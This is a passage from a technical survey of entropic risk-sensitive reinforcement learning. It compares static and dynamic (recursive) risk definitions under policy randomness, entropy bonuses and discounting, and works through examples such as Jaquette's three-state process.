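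One set of returns that fits their formula is 1 for leaving twice, ½ for staying twice and 0 otherwise. The boundary between the two peaks is then at

p = (exp(β/2) + 1) / (exp(β/2) + 2),

which is 0.58 at β = −2, 0.67 at β = 0 and 0.79 at β = 2. With these returns, the agent's own choices are the only source of chance, so the usual recursion would give the mean return at every β and the boundary would stay at 2/3.

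Sinha and colleagues use this effect to train teams of agents that have limited memory and see only part of the state. In their example, two players get 2 if both choose a, 6 if both choose b, and −10 if their choices differ. Each player starts out choosing a with probability 0.9. If the players take turns choosing the reply with the highest mean reward, the first picks a, which has a mean of 0.8 against −8.4 for b, and the pair gets 2. With β above about 0.55, the 10% chance of getting 6 is enough to make the first player pick b, the second follows, and the pair gets 6. This works only if the recursion counts the other player's random choice of action as risk.

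Sinha and colleagues want the best mean return, so they lower β to zero as training goes on. On a box-pushing task with 100 steps, their method scored 2,352, compared with 771 for the same method without the risk-seeking phase.

### Is exploration a risk?

Random actions during training are usually for exploration. Suppose one route gives a total reward of 5 but passes a point where a wrong move brings the total to −5, and a safe route gives 3. If exploration causes the wrong move with probability 0.1, the first route has value 4 under the usual recursion, so the agent takes it. Its static value at β = −1 is about −2.7, so under the static definition the agent takes the safe route. If exploration stops after training, the first route always gives 5, and the agent gets 2 less by taking the safe route. If the random moves continue, the danger remains, and the usual recursion applies no risk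 aversion to it.

*Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR* (2026) gives two reasons to leave the policy's randomness outside the risk measure. First, counting exploration as risk may discourage a risk-averse agent from exploring. Second, since some deterministic policy is optimal, the random policy should become deterministic anyway. The second reason holds only if the agent can choose any deterministic policy.

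Nass, Belousov and Peters (2019), in *Entropic Risk Measure in Policy Search*, examine the first problem with a single parameter θ, which the agent draws from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, and a return of −|θ|. They find that risk-averse updates always shrink σ, which may end exploration too early. Risk-seeking updates may widen it, and can even move m away from the best value. The reason is clearest when the return is linear, say cθ. The static value is then exactly

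cm + βc²σ²/2,

so a risk-averse agent gains by reducing σ even though σ has no effect on the mean. The plain average is cm, which gives no reason to change σ.

Some methods mix the two treatments. Jonnalagadda and colleagues analyse their nested criterion for deterministic policies but search among random ones. They evaluate each random policy through the Markov chain it induces, which merges the action probabilities into the transition probabilities. Randomness in the choice of action therefore counts as risk when it changes the next state, but not when it changes only the immediate reward, because that reward stays outside the exponential.

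### Entropy bonuses and control as inference

Many algorithms add the policy's entropy, −Σ_a π(a | s) log π(a | s), as a bonus to each reward, so that even the best policy is random. The static and dynamic definitions can then disagree about which policy is best.

The bonus has a probabilistic origin, which Sergey Levine's tutorial *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) explains. Introduce a yes-or-no event at every step, called "optimality", whose probability given the state and action is proportional to exp(r). Let the agent initially choose all actions with equal probability, and then condition on optimality at every step. The probability of a trajectory is now proportional to its original probability times exp(R), where R is its return. Conditioning gives an action probability of exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), with

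V(s) = log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)),

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[exp(V(s'))].

The second line is the entropic recursion with β = 1. Conditioning on optimality gives the distribution that the benefactor would choose for a uniformly random policy. The agent can adopt the benefactor's policy but cannot make the environment follow the benefactor's transition probabilities.

For example, suppose one action gives a reward of 1 for sure and another gives 3 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. Under exact inference, the gamble has value log(0.9 + 0.1 exp(3)) ≈ 1.07 and the agent chooses it 52% of the time, although its mean reward is only 0.3. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this optimism an artifact of exact inference. Levine instead looks for the trajectory distribution closest to the exact posterior that keeps the true transition probabilities and starting-state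 distribution. This leads to maximum entropy reinforcement learning, which maximises the expected reward plus the entropy bonus. Q(s, a) is then r(s, a) + E[V(s')], and the agent chooses the gamble only 33% of the time.

In this inference model, one number sets both the randomness of the policy and the attitude to risk. If the modeller divides rewards by a temperature α, exact inference behaves like β = 1/α, so a lower temperature makes the policy both less random and more risk-seeking. Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence*, separate the two. Maximum entropy learning minimises the relative entropy between the agent's trajectory law and the law conditioned on optimality. They replace relative entropy with the Rényi divergence of order κ,

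D_κ(p, q) = (1/(κ − 1)) log Σ_x p(x)^κ q(x)^(1−κ),

which tends to relative entropy as κ approaches 1. They minimise costs, but in terms of rewards, and with κ = 1 − β, the problem is to maximise

(1/β) log E[ exp(β Σ_h (r_h − log π_h(a_h | s_h))) ], for β < 1.

This is the static objective with a bonus of −log π for the action taken. Negative β gives a risk-averse agent, β = 0 gives maximum entropy learning, and exact inference is the limit as β approaches 1.

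The static objective counts the agent's coin flips as risk, yet here they do no harm. Given the Q-values at a state, the objective there works out to

V(s) − D_{1−β}(π, π⋆), where V(s) = log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)) and π⋆(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

The divergence is never negative and is zero only at π = π⋆, so π⋆ is the unique best policy. Under π⋆, the Q-value plus the bonus is Q − log π⋆ = V(s) for every action. If two actions have Q-values 0 and 2, the agent chooses them with probabilities 0.119 and 0.881, and the Q-value plus the bonus is 2.127 for both. Ito and Kashima conclude that the randomness of the optimal policy does not affect its risk sensitivity. When the transitions are deterministic, the same policy is optimal for every β below 1.

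With random transitions, β appears only in Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + ρ_β(V(s')). The usual dynamic recursion with an ordinary entropy bonus has the same optimality equations, because the maximum over policies of the ordinary average of Q − log π is also log Σ_a exp(Q). The static and dynamic definitions therefore agree on the best policy again, as long as the static one uses the bonus −log π for each action.

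The static and dynamic definitions disagree if the static one adds the entropy as a known amount, the same for every action. With Q-values of 0 and 2 and β = −1, the best policy then chooses the better action 99.8% of the time instead of 88.1%, because the bonus no longer offsets the loss from drawing the worse action. Ito and Kashima note that earlier theory for this type of bonus covers only nearly risk-neutral agents. They also study a Rényi entropy bonus, which again gives a policy proportional to exp(Q), but V(s) becomes (1/(1 + β)) log Σ_a exp((1 + β) Q(s, a)), so β affects the values even when the transitions are deterministic.

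*Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization* (2026) extends the link between risk-sensitive control and Rényi divergence to continuous time. The equivalence holds for both risk-averse and risk-seeking agents if the problem satisfies a matching condition throughout the time interval.

The formulations differ in which randomness they count as risk:

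| Formulation | Actions | First state | Transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| static value | yes | yes | yes |
| usual recursion, averaging over starting states | no | no | yes |
| Granados and colleagues | no | no | yes, and reward noise |
| exact inference | yes, but the bonus cancels it | yes, with β = 1 | yes, with β = 1 |
| maximum entropy learning | no | no | no |
| Rényi divergence | yes, but the bonus cancels it at the optimum | yes | yes |
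| static value with an entropy bonus, ordinary or Rényi | yes | yes | yes |

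## What does a discount factor do to the static value?

The agreement theorem also assumes no discounting. With γ < 1, the static and dynamic definitions can disagree about the value of a policy and about which policy is best, even when the policy is deterministic, the starting state is fixed and the rewards are known. This happens because entropic risk lacks positive homogeneity, so multiplying an amount by γ does not generally multiply its entropic risk by γ.

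### The rescaling identity

An exact rule does hold if the risk parameter changes as well:

ρ_β(γX) = γ ρ_{βγ}(X).

The entropic risk of γX at the parameter β is (1/β) log E[exp(βγX)]. Multiplying and dividing by γ gives γ × (1/(βγ)) log E[exp(βγX)], which is γ times the entropic risk of X at the parameter βγ.

For example, the lottery ticket from the introduction, which has a prize of 1000, is worth 32.12 to an agent with β = −0.001. A ticket with a prize of 500 is worth 19.87 to the same agent. This is more than half of 32.12, because risk aversion lowers the value of the smaller gamble by a smaller proportion. It is exactly half of 39.74, the value of the full ticket to an agent with β = −0.0005.

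*Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh, 2023) calls this rule positive quasi-homogeneity and uses it to build a Bellman equation for the static discounted value. Thoppe and colleagues trace the same recursion to Jaquette's 1976 paper, although Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh present the equation as new.

### The fading risk schedule

Let R_t be the return from step t onwards, discounted back to step t, so that R_t = r_t + γR_{t+1}. At the start, the static value is ρ_β(R_0). Shift additivity takes the first reward out of the risk measure, and the rescaling identity takes out the discount factor:

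ρ_β(R_0) = r_0 + ρ_β(γR_1) = r_0 + γ ρ_{βγ}(R_1).

The last term contains the static value of the remaining problem, but with the parameter βγ. Repeating the argument gives βγ² one step later, then βγ³, and so on. Now define V_t(s) as the entropic risk of R_t at the parameter βγ^t, given that the process is in state s at step t. The tower property then gives

V_t(s) = r(s, a) + γ ρ_{βγ^{t+1}}(V_{t+1}(s')), where a = π_t(s),

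and the best achievable value satisfies the same equation with a maximum over actions:

V⋆_t(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ ρ_{βγ^{t+1}}(V⋆_{t+1}(s')) }.

The fixed-risk recursion, by contrast, uses β at every step.

The tower property requires the same β inside and outside, and the fading schedule is consistent with this. When rewards are measured in step-0 units, the agent judges every gamble with the same β. The parameter fades to βγ^t at step t only because V_t is measured in step-t units, each worth γ^t step-0 units.

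Discounting also limits the adversary who distorts the odds. It shrinks the rewards that the adversary can take from a risk-averse agent, but not the amount added to the agent's value for each unit of relative entropy. Measured in undiscounted rewards at step t, that amount is 1/(|β|γ^t), so the adversary gains very little by distorting the odds late in the process.

With β = −1 and γ = 0.9, the risk parameter is −0.349 after 10 steps, −0.122 after 20 and −0.005 after 50. The agent's preferences therefore approach those of an agent that maximises the mean. The best action in a given state may change over time, even though the rewards and transition probabilities stay the same.

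With a finite horizon, one backward pass solves the equations. Hau and colleagues prove that some deterministic policy that depends only on the state and the step is optimal, as in the undiscounted case. With an infinite horizon, however, each equation depends on the next, so there is no last equation to start from. Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control*, stop the process after n steps and solve the equations twice, replacing the rest of the return first with its lowest possible total and then with its highest. The true value lies between the two solutions, which differ by at most 2γ^n M/(1 − γ), where M is the largest absolute reward. Both solutions therefore converge to the true value as n grows, so the infinite system determines it, and the actions that attain the maxima form an optimal policy.

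### Adding the current discount to the state

Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz write the same recursion with a constant β. They add the current discount weight z to the state. It starts at 1, and each step multiplies it by γ:

W(s, z) = max over a of { z r(s, a) + ρ_β(W(s', γz)) }.

In this form, the rewards shrink over time while the risk parameter β stays fixed. The two forms are equivalent because W(s, z) is z times the best static value from state s at the parameter βz. Shift additivity means the state need not include the rewards collected so far. If γ = 1, z never changes and the recursion reduces to the ordinary undiscounted one.

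On this larger state, the optimal policy is stationary and time-consistent. The agent needs to know only the original state and the current discount weight, γ^t. The optimal action in the same original state may differ between visits because the discount weight changes.

### Jaquette's example

Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz take a small example from Jaquette's 1976 paper. The process has three states, and the agent has a choice only in state 1:

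- **f** pays nothing now and leads to state 2 or state 3 with equal probability.
- **g** pays 1 now and leads to state 2 with probability 0.9 and to state 3 with probability 0.1.

State 2 pays nothing, state 3 pays 8, and both lead back to state 1. The discount factor is ½ and β = −1.

The agent plays one gamble every two steps. From state 1, the reward of 8 arrives one step later and is discounted to 4. So f gives 0 or 4 with equal probability, for a mean of 2, while g gives 1 with probability 0.9 and 5 with probability 0.1, for a mean of 1.4. A risk-neutral agent always chooses f, but an agent following the fixed-risk recursion always chooses g.

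Each round comes two steps after the previous one, so the discount weight and the risk parameter both fall by a factor of four. The gambles are independent across rounds, so the static value is the sum over rounds of the discount weight times the entropic risk of that round's gamble, computed at that round's risk parameter.

| Round | Discount weight | Risk parameter | Value of f | Value of g | Better choice |
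|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.675 | 1.103 | g |
| 2 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 1.520 | 1.261 | f |
| 3 | 0.0625 | −0.0625 | 1.875 | 1.358 | f |
| 4 | 0.0156 | −0.0156 | 1.969 | 1.389 | f |

The two gambles are equally good when the parameter is about −0.456. The schedule passes this value between rounds 1 and 2, so the static optimum is to choose g once and then f in every later round.

| Policy | Mean return | Static value |
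|---|---|---|
| always f | 2.67 | 1.21 |
| always g | 1.87 | 1.53 |
| g once, then f | 2.07 | 1.64 |

Always choosing g is the best stationary policy, and it falls short of the optimum by about 0.11.

The optimal plan is also not time-consistent in the usual sense. Suppose the agent returns to state 1 after round 1 and solves the problem again with β = −1. The problem is the same as at the start, so she chooses g again, and likewise in every later round. She ends up with 1.53 instead of 1.64. To follow her original plan, she has to remember that her parameter is now −0.25.

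### Why the policy eventually stops changing

In Jaquette's example, the policy changes once and then stays the same. A policy is ultimately stationary if it uses the same decision rule from some step onwards. Jaquette proved that with finitely many states and actions, for every β and every γ < 1, some ultimately stationary policy is optimal.

Bäuerle and colleagues give a new proof. They first show that for every γ there is an interval of parameters next to zero on which one stationary policy is optimal. For negative β, the argument runs as follows:

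1. Rewards are bounded, so E[exp(βR)] is a convergent power series in β for each stationary policy. The difference between two such series is either zero everywhere or has finitely many zeros in any bounded interval. So close enough to zero, one of the two policies is at least as good as the other at every β. There are finitely many stationary policies and states, so a single interval works for all of them. On it, one stationary policy u is the best of the stationary policies.
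2. Suppose that in some state it were better to take a different action once and then follow u, for every β in a short interval next to zero. One step later the parameter is βγ, which is still in the interval, so deviating in that state for two steps would be better still, and so on. In the limit, the deviation becomes a stationary policy that beats u, which is a contradiction.
3. Since no single deviation helps, the agent can take any other policy that agrees with u after n steps and replace its decisions with those of u, from the last deviation to the first, without losing value. Discounting makes everything after step n negligible for large n, so u is optimal among all policies.

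For larger risk aversion, the schedule β, βγ, βγ², … enters this interval after finitely many steps, and the agent can follow u from then on. If the interval runs from b < 0 to 0, this takes at most log(β/b)/log(1/γ) steps, rounded up. When β = 10b, the bound is 22 steps at γ = 0.9 and 230 at γ = 0.99. In Jaquette's example, b is −0.456 and the formula gives 1.13, so the policy settles by step 2, the start of round 2.

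Jaquette published a proof in 1973. Bäuerle and colleagues found several of its steps hard to verify and showed that one inequality fails on the interval Jaquette gave. They repaired the proof by shortening the interval a second time, so the theorem still holds.

The final policy u is always optimal for a risk-neutral agent. Bäuerle and colleagues show that if several policies share the best mean return, a risk-averse agent ends with the one that has the lowest second moment. If there is still a tie, the agent takes the one with the highest third moment, then the lowest fourth, and so on. A risk-seeking agent prefers the highest value of each moment.

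The theorem can fail with infinitely many states, and Bäuerle and colleagues point to a 1998 counterexample by Brau-Rojas, Cavazos-Cadena and Fernández-Gaucherand. In a simpler example, the process jumps at every step to state k = 1, 2, 3, … with probability 2^(−k), whatever the agent does. In state k, the agent chooses between a reward of 0 and a gamble that gives 1/k plus either +1 or −1 with equal probability. It accepts the gamble when the absolute value of its current risk parameter is below about 2/k. With β = −1 and γ = 0.9, it accepts in states 1 and 2 at step 0, in states 1 to 16 at step 20, and in states 1 to 388 at step 50. The agent eventually starts to accept in every state, but at every step there are still states in which it declines, so its decision rule never stops changing.

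### How stable the switching time is

Even with few states, the switch may come late and be sensitive to the parameters. Bäuerle and colleagues study an agent who enters a lottery every second step and collects any prize one step later. She can pay 1 for an 80% chance of winning 7, enter free for a 50% chance, or receive 1 and enter with a 20% chance. With β = −1 and γ = 0.95, the best plan is to receive 1 in the first four lotteries and pay 1 from the fifth onwards. Its static value is about 22.8, compared with 21.4 for always paying, 15.6 for always receiving and 15.5 for always entering free.

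For β between about −0.67 and 0.43, paying 1 is best from the start, so there is no switch at any discount factor from 0.9 to 0.995. For β outside this range, the switching time grows without limit as γ approaches 1, because the parameter takes longer and longer to fade. With the prize reduced to 3.5, the risk-neutral choice changes from receiving 1 to paying 1 at γ ≈ 0.952, and the switching time no longer moves in one direction as γ rises.

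At a fixed γ, the switching time changes only finitely often as β moves across a bounded range. Its dependence on γ can be less regular because the interval [b, 0] can change abruptly. Bäuerle and colleagues show this with a single choice between two options:

- Option A pays ¼ now. At the next step, the agent pays 1 and flips a fair coin for +1 or −1. One step later she receives 1.
- Option B pays 0.2 with probability 0.9 at the next step, and costs 1.8 with probability 0.1.

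The mean of A is (γ − ½)² and the mean of B is zero, so a risk-neutral agent prefers A at every γ except ½, where the means tie. But A has the higher variance, so near γ = ½ a tiny amount of risk aversion makes B better. At γ = 0.51, A stays optimal only for β between 0 and about −0.0012. At γ = ½, B is optimal from β = 0 down to about −3.49, beyond which its larger possible loss makes A better. For an agent with β = −1, the formula for the number of steps before the policy settles therefore gives ten at γ = 0.51 and none at γ = 0.5. The formula gives only an upper limit, and here the agent chooses just once, so its policy never switches. Bäuerle and colleagues prove that the interval can be longer at a single discount factor than at all nearby ones, but cannot suddenly be shorter.

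### Planning with a risk-neutral tail

Nobody usually knows the switching time in advance, so a planner needs a method that works without it. Hau and colleagues use the fact that the agent is almost risk-neutral after many steps:

1. Solve the ordinary risk-neutral problem. This gives a stationary policy and its value v(s).
2. Choose a number of steps T and set V_T(s) = v(s).
3. Work backwards from step T − 1 to step 0 with the fading schedule, and record the best action in each state at each step.
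4. Follow the recorded actions for the first T steps and the risk-neutral policy afterwards.

Thoppe and colleagues note that Kumar and others proposed a method of this kind in 2019. Each backward step takes as much computation as in the undiscounted problem.

Hoeffding's lemma bounds the loss. If X lies in an interval of width Δ, the lemma gives

E[exp(βX)] ≤ exp(β E[X] + β²Δ²/8).

Taking logarithms and dividing by β shows that ρ_β(X) differs from the mean by at most |β|Δ²/8. If the rewards lie in an interval of width d, the return from any step onwards lies in an interval of width Δ = d/(1 − γ). At step T the parameter is βγ^T, so for any policy the entropic risk of the remaining return is within

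ε = |β| γ^T Δ² / 8

of its mean.

For negative β, entropic risk is never above the mean, so the best possible value at step T is at most v(s). The risk-neutral policy has mean v(s), so its value is at least v(s) − ε. The loss from step T onwards is therefore at most ε. Each backward step multiplies an error by at most γ, because the recursion is monotone and a constant passes through ρ unchanged before γ shrinks it. After T backward steps, the total loss is at most

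|β| γ^{2T} Δ² / 8.

One factor of γ^T comes from the risk parameter shrinking over time, and the other from discounting the loss back to the start. The planner's first T actions are optimal for a slightly optimistic final value, but the bound covers this error. For positive β, the same bound holds with the inequalities reversed.

With β = −1, γ = 0.9 and rewards that span an interval of width 1, Δ = 10 and the bound is 12.5 × 0.81^T, which drops below 0.01 at T = 34. If the planner follows an arbitrary policy after step T, the loss from that point can be as large as the whole range of 10, so the bound weakens to 10 × 0.9^T, which drops below 0.01 at T = 66.

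| Planned steps T | Remaining parameter | Bound with risk-neutral tail | Bound with arbitrary tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.349 | 1.52 | 3.49 |
| 20 | −0.122 | 0.185 | 1.22 |
| 34 | −0.028 | 0.0097 | 0.278 |
| 66 | −0.00096 | 0.00001 | 0.0096 |

Making β ten times larger adds only 11 steps, because the bound falls exponentially with the number of steps. Raising γ adds far more steps. At γ = 0.99 and β = −1, Δ is 100 and the method needs 584 steps.

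Hau and colleagues explain that shrinking all rewards doesn't reduce the relative error, even though the bound grows with the square of the range. By the rescaling identity, an agent who divides her rewards by 100 must multiply β by 100 to keep the same preferences, and the relative error is then unchanged.

Hau and colleagues also tested how much the fading schedule matters. They searched for the policy with the highest entropic value at risk at the 10% level, once with the fading schedule and once with a constant parameter, typically trying 20 to 50 values of β. They simulated each policy for 100,000 runs of 100 steps. On a river-swimming problem, the policy with the fading schedule scored 303 and the one with the constant parameter scored 217. On a machine-replacement problem, the scores were −6.73 and −10.00. The difference was small on two inventory problems. The risk-neutral policy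 scored 300 on the river problem and −6.53 on machine replacement, so the constant parameter did worse than no risk aversion on both problems.

### Does the tail ignore too much risk?

Thoppe and colleagues correctly object that a risk-neutral tail ignores the risk aversion that remains at step T, but the resulting loss is small when enough steps are planned. In the numerical example, the remaining parameter at step 34 is −0.028. Ignoring it can lose up to 0.35, measured at step 34, out of a range of 10. The static objective values everything from the start, so the relevant figure is the discounted loss, 0.0097.

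The loss can also be exactly zero. After the switching time, the agent's best policy is a risk-neutral optimum, so if that optimum is unique, using it for the tail loses nothing. In Jaquette's example, planning a single step gives the full optimum, which is to choose g once and then f, although the bound for T = 1 is 8. The bound is loose because it must hold for the worst process with the same range of rewards.

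If several policies tie for the best mean, an ordinary risk-neutral solver may return a riskier one. For example, it might choose A over B at γ = ½, although A has higher variance. The resulting loss still satisfies the bound, and the planner can avoid it by choosing the tied policy with the lowest second moment.

The objection is stronger when T is small. With T = 0, the agent follows the risk-neutral policy from the start, which in Jaquette's example means always choosing f and getting 1.21 instead of 1.64. Thoppe and colleagues want a policy that is stationary from the outset. The method of Hau and colleagues does not help with that, because it produces T separate decision rules before the tail. It also requires the transition probabilities. However, it comes as close to the static optimum as the planner wishes, which a stationary policy cannot always do. In Jaquette's example, no stationary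 policy gets above 1.53.

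## How far is the fixed-risk recursion from the static objective?

Under discounting, the static value needs a risk parameter that fades from step to step, and its optimal policy may change over time. Many papers avoid both complications by keeping β constant. For a deterministic stationary policy π, the fixed-risk recursion is

U^π(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ ρ_β(U^π(s')),

and the best achievable value satisfies

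U⋆(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ ρ_β(U⋆(s')) }.

The exact recursion for the static value has βγ^{t+1} at step t where this one has β.

### One equation for every step

These equations define a value only if each has exactly one bounded solution. Suppose two candidate value functions U₁ and U₂ differ by at most d in every state, so U₁ lies between U₂ − d and U₂ + d. By monotonicity and shift additivity, ρ_β(U₁(s')) then lies between ρ_β(U₂(s')) − d and ρ_β(U₂(s')) + d. The reward is the same for both candidates and the risk term is multiplied by γ, so after one update the candidates differ by at most γd. Taking the maximum over actions keeps this bound, because a maximum cannot change by more than the largest change in any option. The update is therefore a γ-contraction. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, each equation has exactly one bounded solution, and repeated updates converge to it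 from any bounded starting function.

The factor γ does not depend on β, so planning takes no more updates than in the risk-neutral case. Mortensen and Talebi show that, with rewards between 0 and 1, log(1/((1 − γ)ε)) / log(1/γ) updates bring the estimate within ε of the optimal value. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, that is 66 updates.

Choosing a maximising action in each state gives a stationary policy with value U⋆, and no other policy does better, even one that changes over time. Applying any policy's update to U⋆ gives a function no larger than U⋆, and by monotonicity this remains true after any number of updates. After n updates, the starting function changes the result by at most an amount proportional to γⁿ, which shrinks to zero, so the policy's value cannot exceed U⋆. An agent who solves the problem again later solves the same equation and finds the same policy.

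Jonnalagadda and colleagues prove that policy iteration also works. It computes the value of the current policy, switches to the maximising actions, and repeats. The value never falls, so with finitely many states and actions the procedure stops at an optimal policy.

### Discount inside or outside the logarithm

Porteus's equation from 1975, in the form that Thoppe and colleagues study, shrinks the next state's value before taking its entropic risk:

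U(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + ρ_β(γ U(s')) }.

The discount is now inside the logarithm. By the rescaling identity, ρ_β(γU) = γ ρ_{βγ}(U), so Porteus's equation with parameter β is the fixed-risk recursion with parameter βγ, and the proofs above cover both. The same β therefore has a slightly different meaning in different papers. Mortensen and Talebi, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, and Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz put the discount outside the logarithm.

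The exponential form makes the difference easy to see. Let W = exp(βU), and let W_β be the static exponential average at parameter β. For a fixed policy,

- static: W_β(s) = exp(βr) E[W_{βγ}(s')];
- Porteus: W(s) = exp(βr) E[W(s')^γ];
- discount outside: W(s) = exp(βr) (E[W(s')])^γ.

As in the undiscounted case, a risk-averse agent minimises the right-hand side over actions, so the maximum that Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz print in the last equation should be a minimum.

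Jonnalagadda and colleagues bound the effect of moving the discount. For negative β, the discount-outside value is never above Porteus's value, and it is lower by at most

γ|β|σ²/2,

where σ² is the largest variance that the next state's value can have as the adversary's tilt goes from zero to full strength. For positive β the order reverses. One might expect the error to build up over the horizon. It does not, because the error in a single step is proportional to γ(1 − γ), and the factor 1 − γ cancels the 1/(1 − γ) from adding up the steps. The variance can still grow with the horizon. If the rewards span an interval of width d, the bound is at most γ|β|d² / (8(1 − γ)²).

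### The recursion exaggerates the attitude to risk

For a risk-averse agent, both recursions are pessimistic about the static objective. Thoppe and colleagues prove this for Porteus's equation with Jensen's inequality. Let R₁ be the return from step 1 onwards, discounted back to step 1, and let Z = exp(βR₁). The whole return is r₀ + γR₁, so the static exponential average is

X(s) = exp(βr₀) E[Z^γ].

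For γ between 0 and 1 the function z^γ is concave, and Jensen's inequality gives E[Z^γ | s₁] ≤ (E[Z | s₁])^γ. The bracket on the right is the static average from state s₁, so

X(s) ≤ exp(βr₀) E[X(s₁)^γ].

The right-hand side is Porteus's update applied to X. Because the update is monotone, repeating it never lowers the result, and the results converge to Porteus's solution. X is therefore at most exp(βU). When β is negative, a larger exponential average means a lower value, so U is at most the static value. When β is positive, U is at least the static value.

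Jonnalagadda and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the fact that ρ_β rises with β. At every step the recursion uses a parameter further from zero than the static schedule does, so it makes a risk-averse agent more risk-averse and a risk-seeking agent more risk-seeking. In Jaquette's example, always choosing g is worth 1.40 with the discount outside, 1.47 under Porteus's equation and 1.53 under the static definition.

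The adversary from the introduction explains the order of these three numbers. Let KL_t be the relative entropy of the adversary's distortion of the transition at step t. For negative β, the three values are the minimum over distorted laws Q of

- static: E_Q[ Σ_t (γ^t r_t + KL_t / |β|) ];
- Porteus: E_Q[ Σ_t γ^t (r_t + KL_t / |β|) ];
- discount outside: E_Q[ Σ_t γ^t (r_t + γ KL_t / |β|) ].

The recursions discount both the rewards and the adversary's penalty for distorting the probabilities, so the penalty is smaller than in the static objective and the adversary lowers the value more.

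The recursion has some practical use because it gives a lower bound on the static value of any stationary policy. Thoppe and colleagues show that the recursion's optimal policy has the highest such bound. The Chernoff bound from the introduction also holds with U in place of the static value, because U is no higher.

### How large the gap can be

The pessimism is bounded. Jonnalagadda and colleagues first show that changing the risk parameter by δ changes the entropic risk of X by at most |δ|Δ²/8, where Δ is the width of the range of X. At step t the recursion's parameter is β and the static one is βγ^{t+1}, a difference of |β|(1 − γ^{t+1}). With Δ the range of U across states, the error made at step t and discounted to the start is at most

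γ^{t+1} (1 − γ^{t+1}) |β| Δ² / 8.

The sum of γ^{t+1} − γ^{2(t+1)} over all steps is γ/(1 − γ) − γ²/(1 − γ²) = γ/(1 − γ²). So for a fixed policy, the recursion with the discount outside differs from the static value by at most

|β| γ Δ² / (8(1 − γ²)).

Since Δ is at most d/(1 − γ), the gap is at most |β|γd² / (8(1 − γ²)(1 − γ)²). For a fixed policy and discount factor, the gap therefore shrinks at least as fast as |β| as β approaches 0. As γ approaches 1, the bound grows like |β|d² / (16(1 − γ)³).

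This last bound is useful only when |β| is very small. With d = 1 and γ = 0.9 it equals 59.2 × |β|, while the return has a range of only 10, so the bound is informative only for |β| below about 0.17. At γ = 0.99 that threshold falls to about 0.0016. The version with Δ is tighter, but the same one-step argument also bounds the distance between the recursion and the plain mean, and that bound is only 1 + γ times as large. The result mainly shows that both criteria are close to risk-neutral when β is small.

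The gap disappears in several cases:

- The transitions are deterministic, so there is no risk to measure.
- The return is certain although the path is random, so that all the states the process can move to next have the same value.
- β = 0, where both definitions give the mean.
- γ = 0, where only the first reward counts.
- For Porteus's equation only, all the chance lies in the first transition. The static schedule also uses βγ there, so the two calculations are identical.

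In other cases, the recursion with the discount outside gives a risk-averse agent a strictly lower value than the static objective does, because the entropic risk of an uncertain amount increases strictly with β.

### A policy that is best for the recursion and poor for the static objective

A gap in value would do no harm if both definitions ranked policies alike. Thoppe and colleagues construct a process with three states where they do not. The agent has β = −1 and a choice only in state s:

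- **a** pays nothing and leads to the high state or the low state with equal probability.
- **b** pays ½ and leads to the high state with probability ¼ and to the low state with probability ¾.

The high state gives a reward of 4, the low state gives 0, and both lead back to s. Every policy keeps visiting all three states, so there is no trap.

Under Porteus's equation, what follows the return to s is the same for both actions. The advantage of b over a is therefore

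½ − log[ (3 + exp(−4γ)) / (2(1 + exp(−4γ))) ].

The fraction is below 3/2, and log(3/2) is about 0.405, so b is better at every γ.

The static value is the sum of the rounds' values, each computed with a risk parameter that shrinks toward zero from round to round. When γ is close to 1, b gives a round a higher value while the parameter is below about −0.75, and a does afterwards. At γ = 0.99 the switch happens at step 30, and nearly three quarters of the discounted weight comes after it. The table gives the values from state s of always choosing a and always choosing b.

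| γ | Porteus, always a | Porteus, always b | Static, always a | Static, always b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.51 | 4.10 | 5.72 | 5.18 |
| 0.99 | 33.9 | 39.3 | 59.9 | 51.9 |
| 0.999 | 338 | 391 | 602 | 519 |

From s, always choosing a has the higher static value for every γ above about 0.74. To find the limit, Thoppe and colleagues treat the sum over rounds as an integral over the fading parameter. Multiplied by 1 − γ, the static value of always choosing action i tends to

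½ [ c_i − ∫₀¹ (log M_i(u) / u) du ],

where c_i is the reward in s, and M_i(u) = E[exp(−uR)] for the reward R in the next state. Numerically this is 0.602 for a and 0.519 for b. The loss from following b therefore grows without limit, at about 0.083/(1 − γ), and Thoppe and colleagues prove that the ratio of a's exponential average to b's tends to zero.

"Arbitrarily worse" is correct for the exponential average and for the absolute loss in value. The relative loss is moderate, because b's static value is still about 86% of a's as γ approaches 1.

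At γ = 0.99, Porteus's equation selects a for every β between about −0.74 and 0. A user who wants the static optimum at β = −1 could therefore run the recursion with a β closer to 0, but choosing that β requires already knowing the static ranking.

### Problems that come to an end

Thoppe and colleagues also prove that the definitions can agree as γ approaches 1. They assume that rewards are nonnegative, that the process has absorbing states with zero reward, and that every stationary policy reaches those states with probability 1. Let K be the largest expected number of steps before this happens, not counting the first. For negative β, the best exponential averages that stationary policies achieve under the two definitions differ by at most K(1 − γ).

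The proof compares both values with the undiscounted problem, where the definitions agree. With negative β and nonnegative rewards, every exponential average y lies between 0 and 1. Discounting lowers the return, so the undiscounted average is at most the static one, which is at most Porteus's. Porteus's equation differs from the undiscounted recursion only in replacing y with y^γ at each step, and y^γ − y is at most 1 − γ. Summing this error over the expected remaining steps bounds the gap by K(1 − γ).

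This is a statement about exponential averages, which can be tiny, so an equal error in value may be much larger. If the largest reward is r_max, Jensen's inequality shows that the static average is at least exp(−|β| r_max (K + 1)). The optimal values then differ by at most

K(1 − γ) exp(|β| r_max (K + 1)) / |β|.

The gap still vanishes in proportion to 1 − γ, but the constant can be enormous when |β| or K is large.

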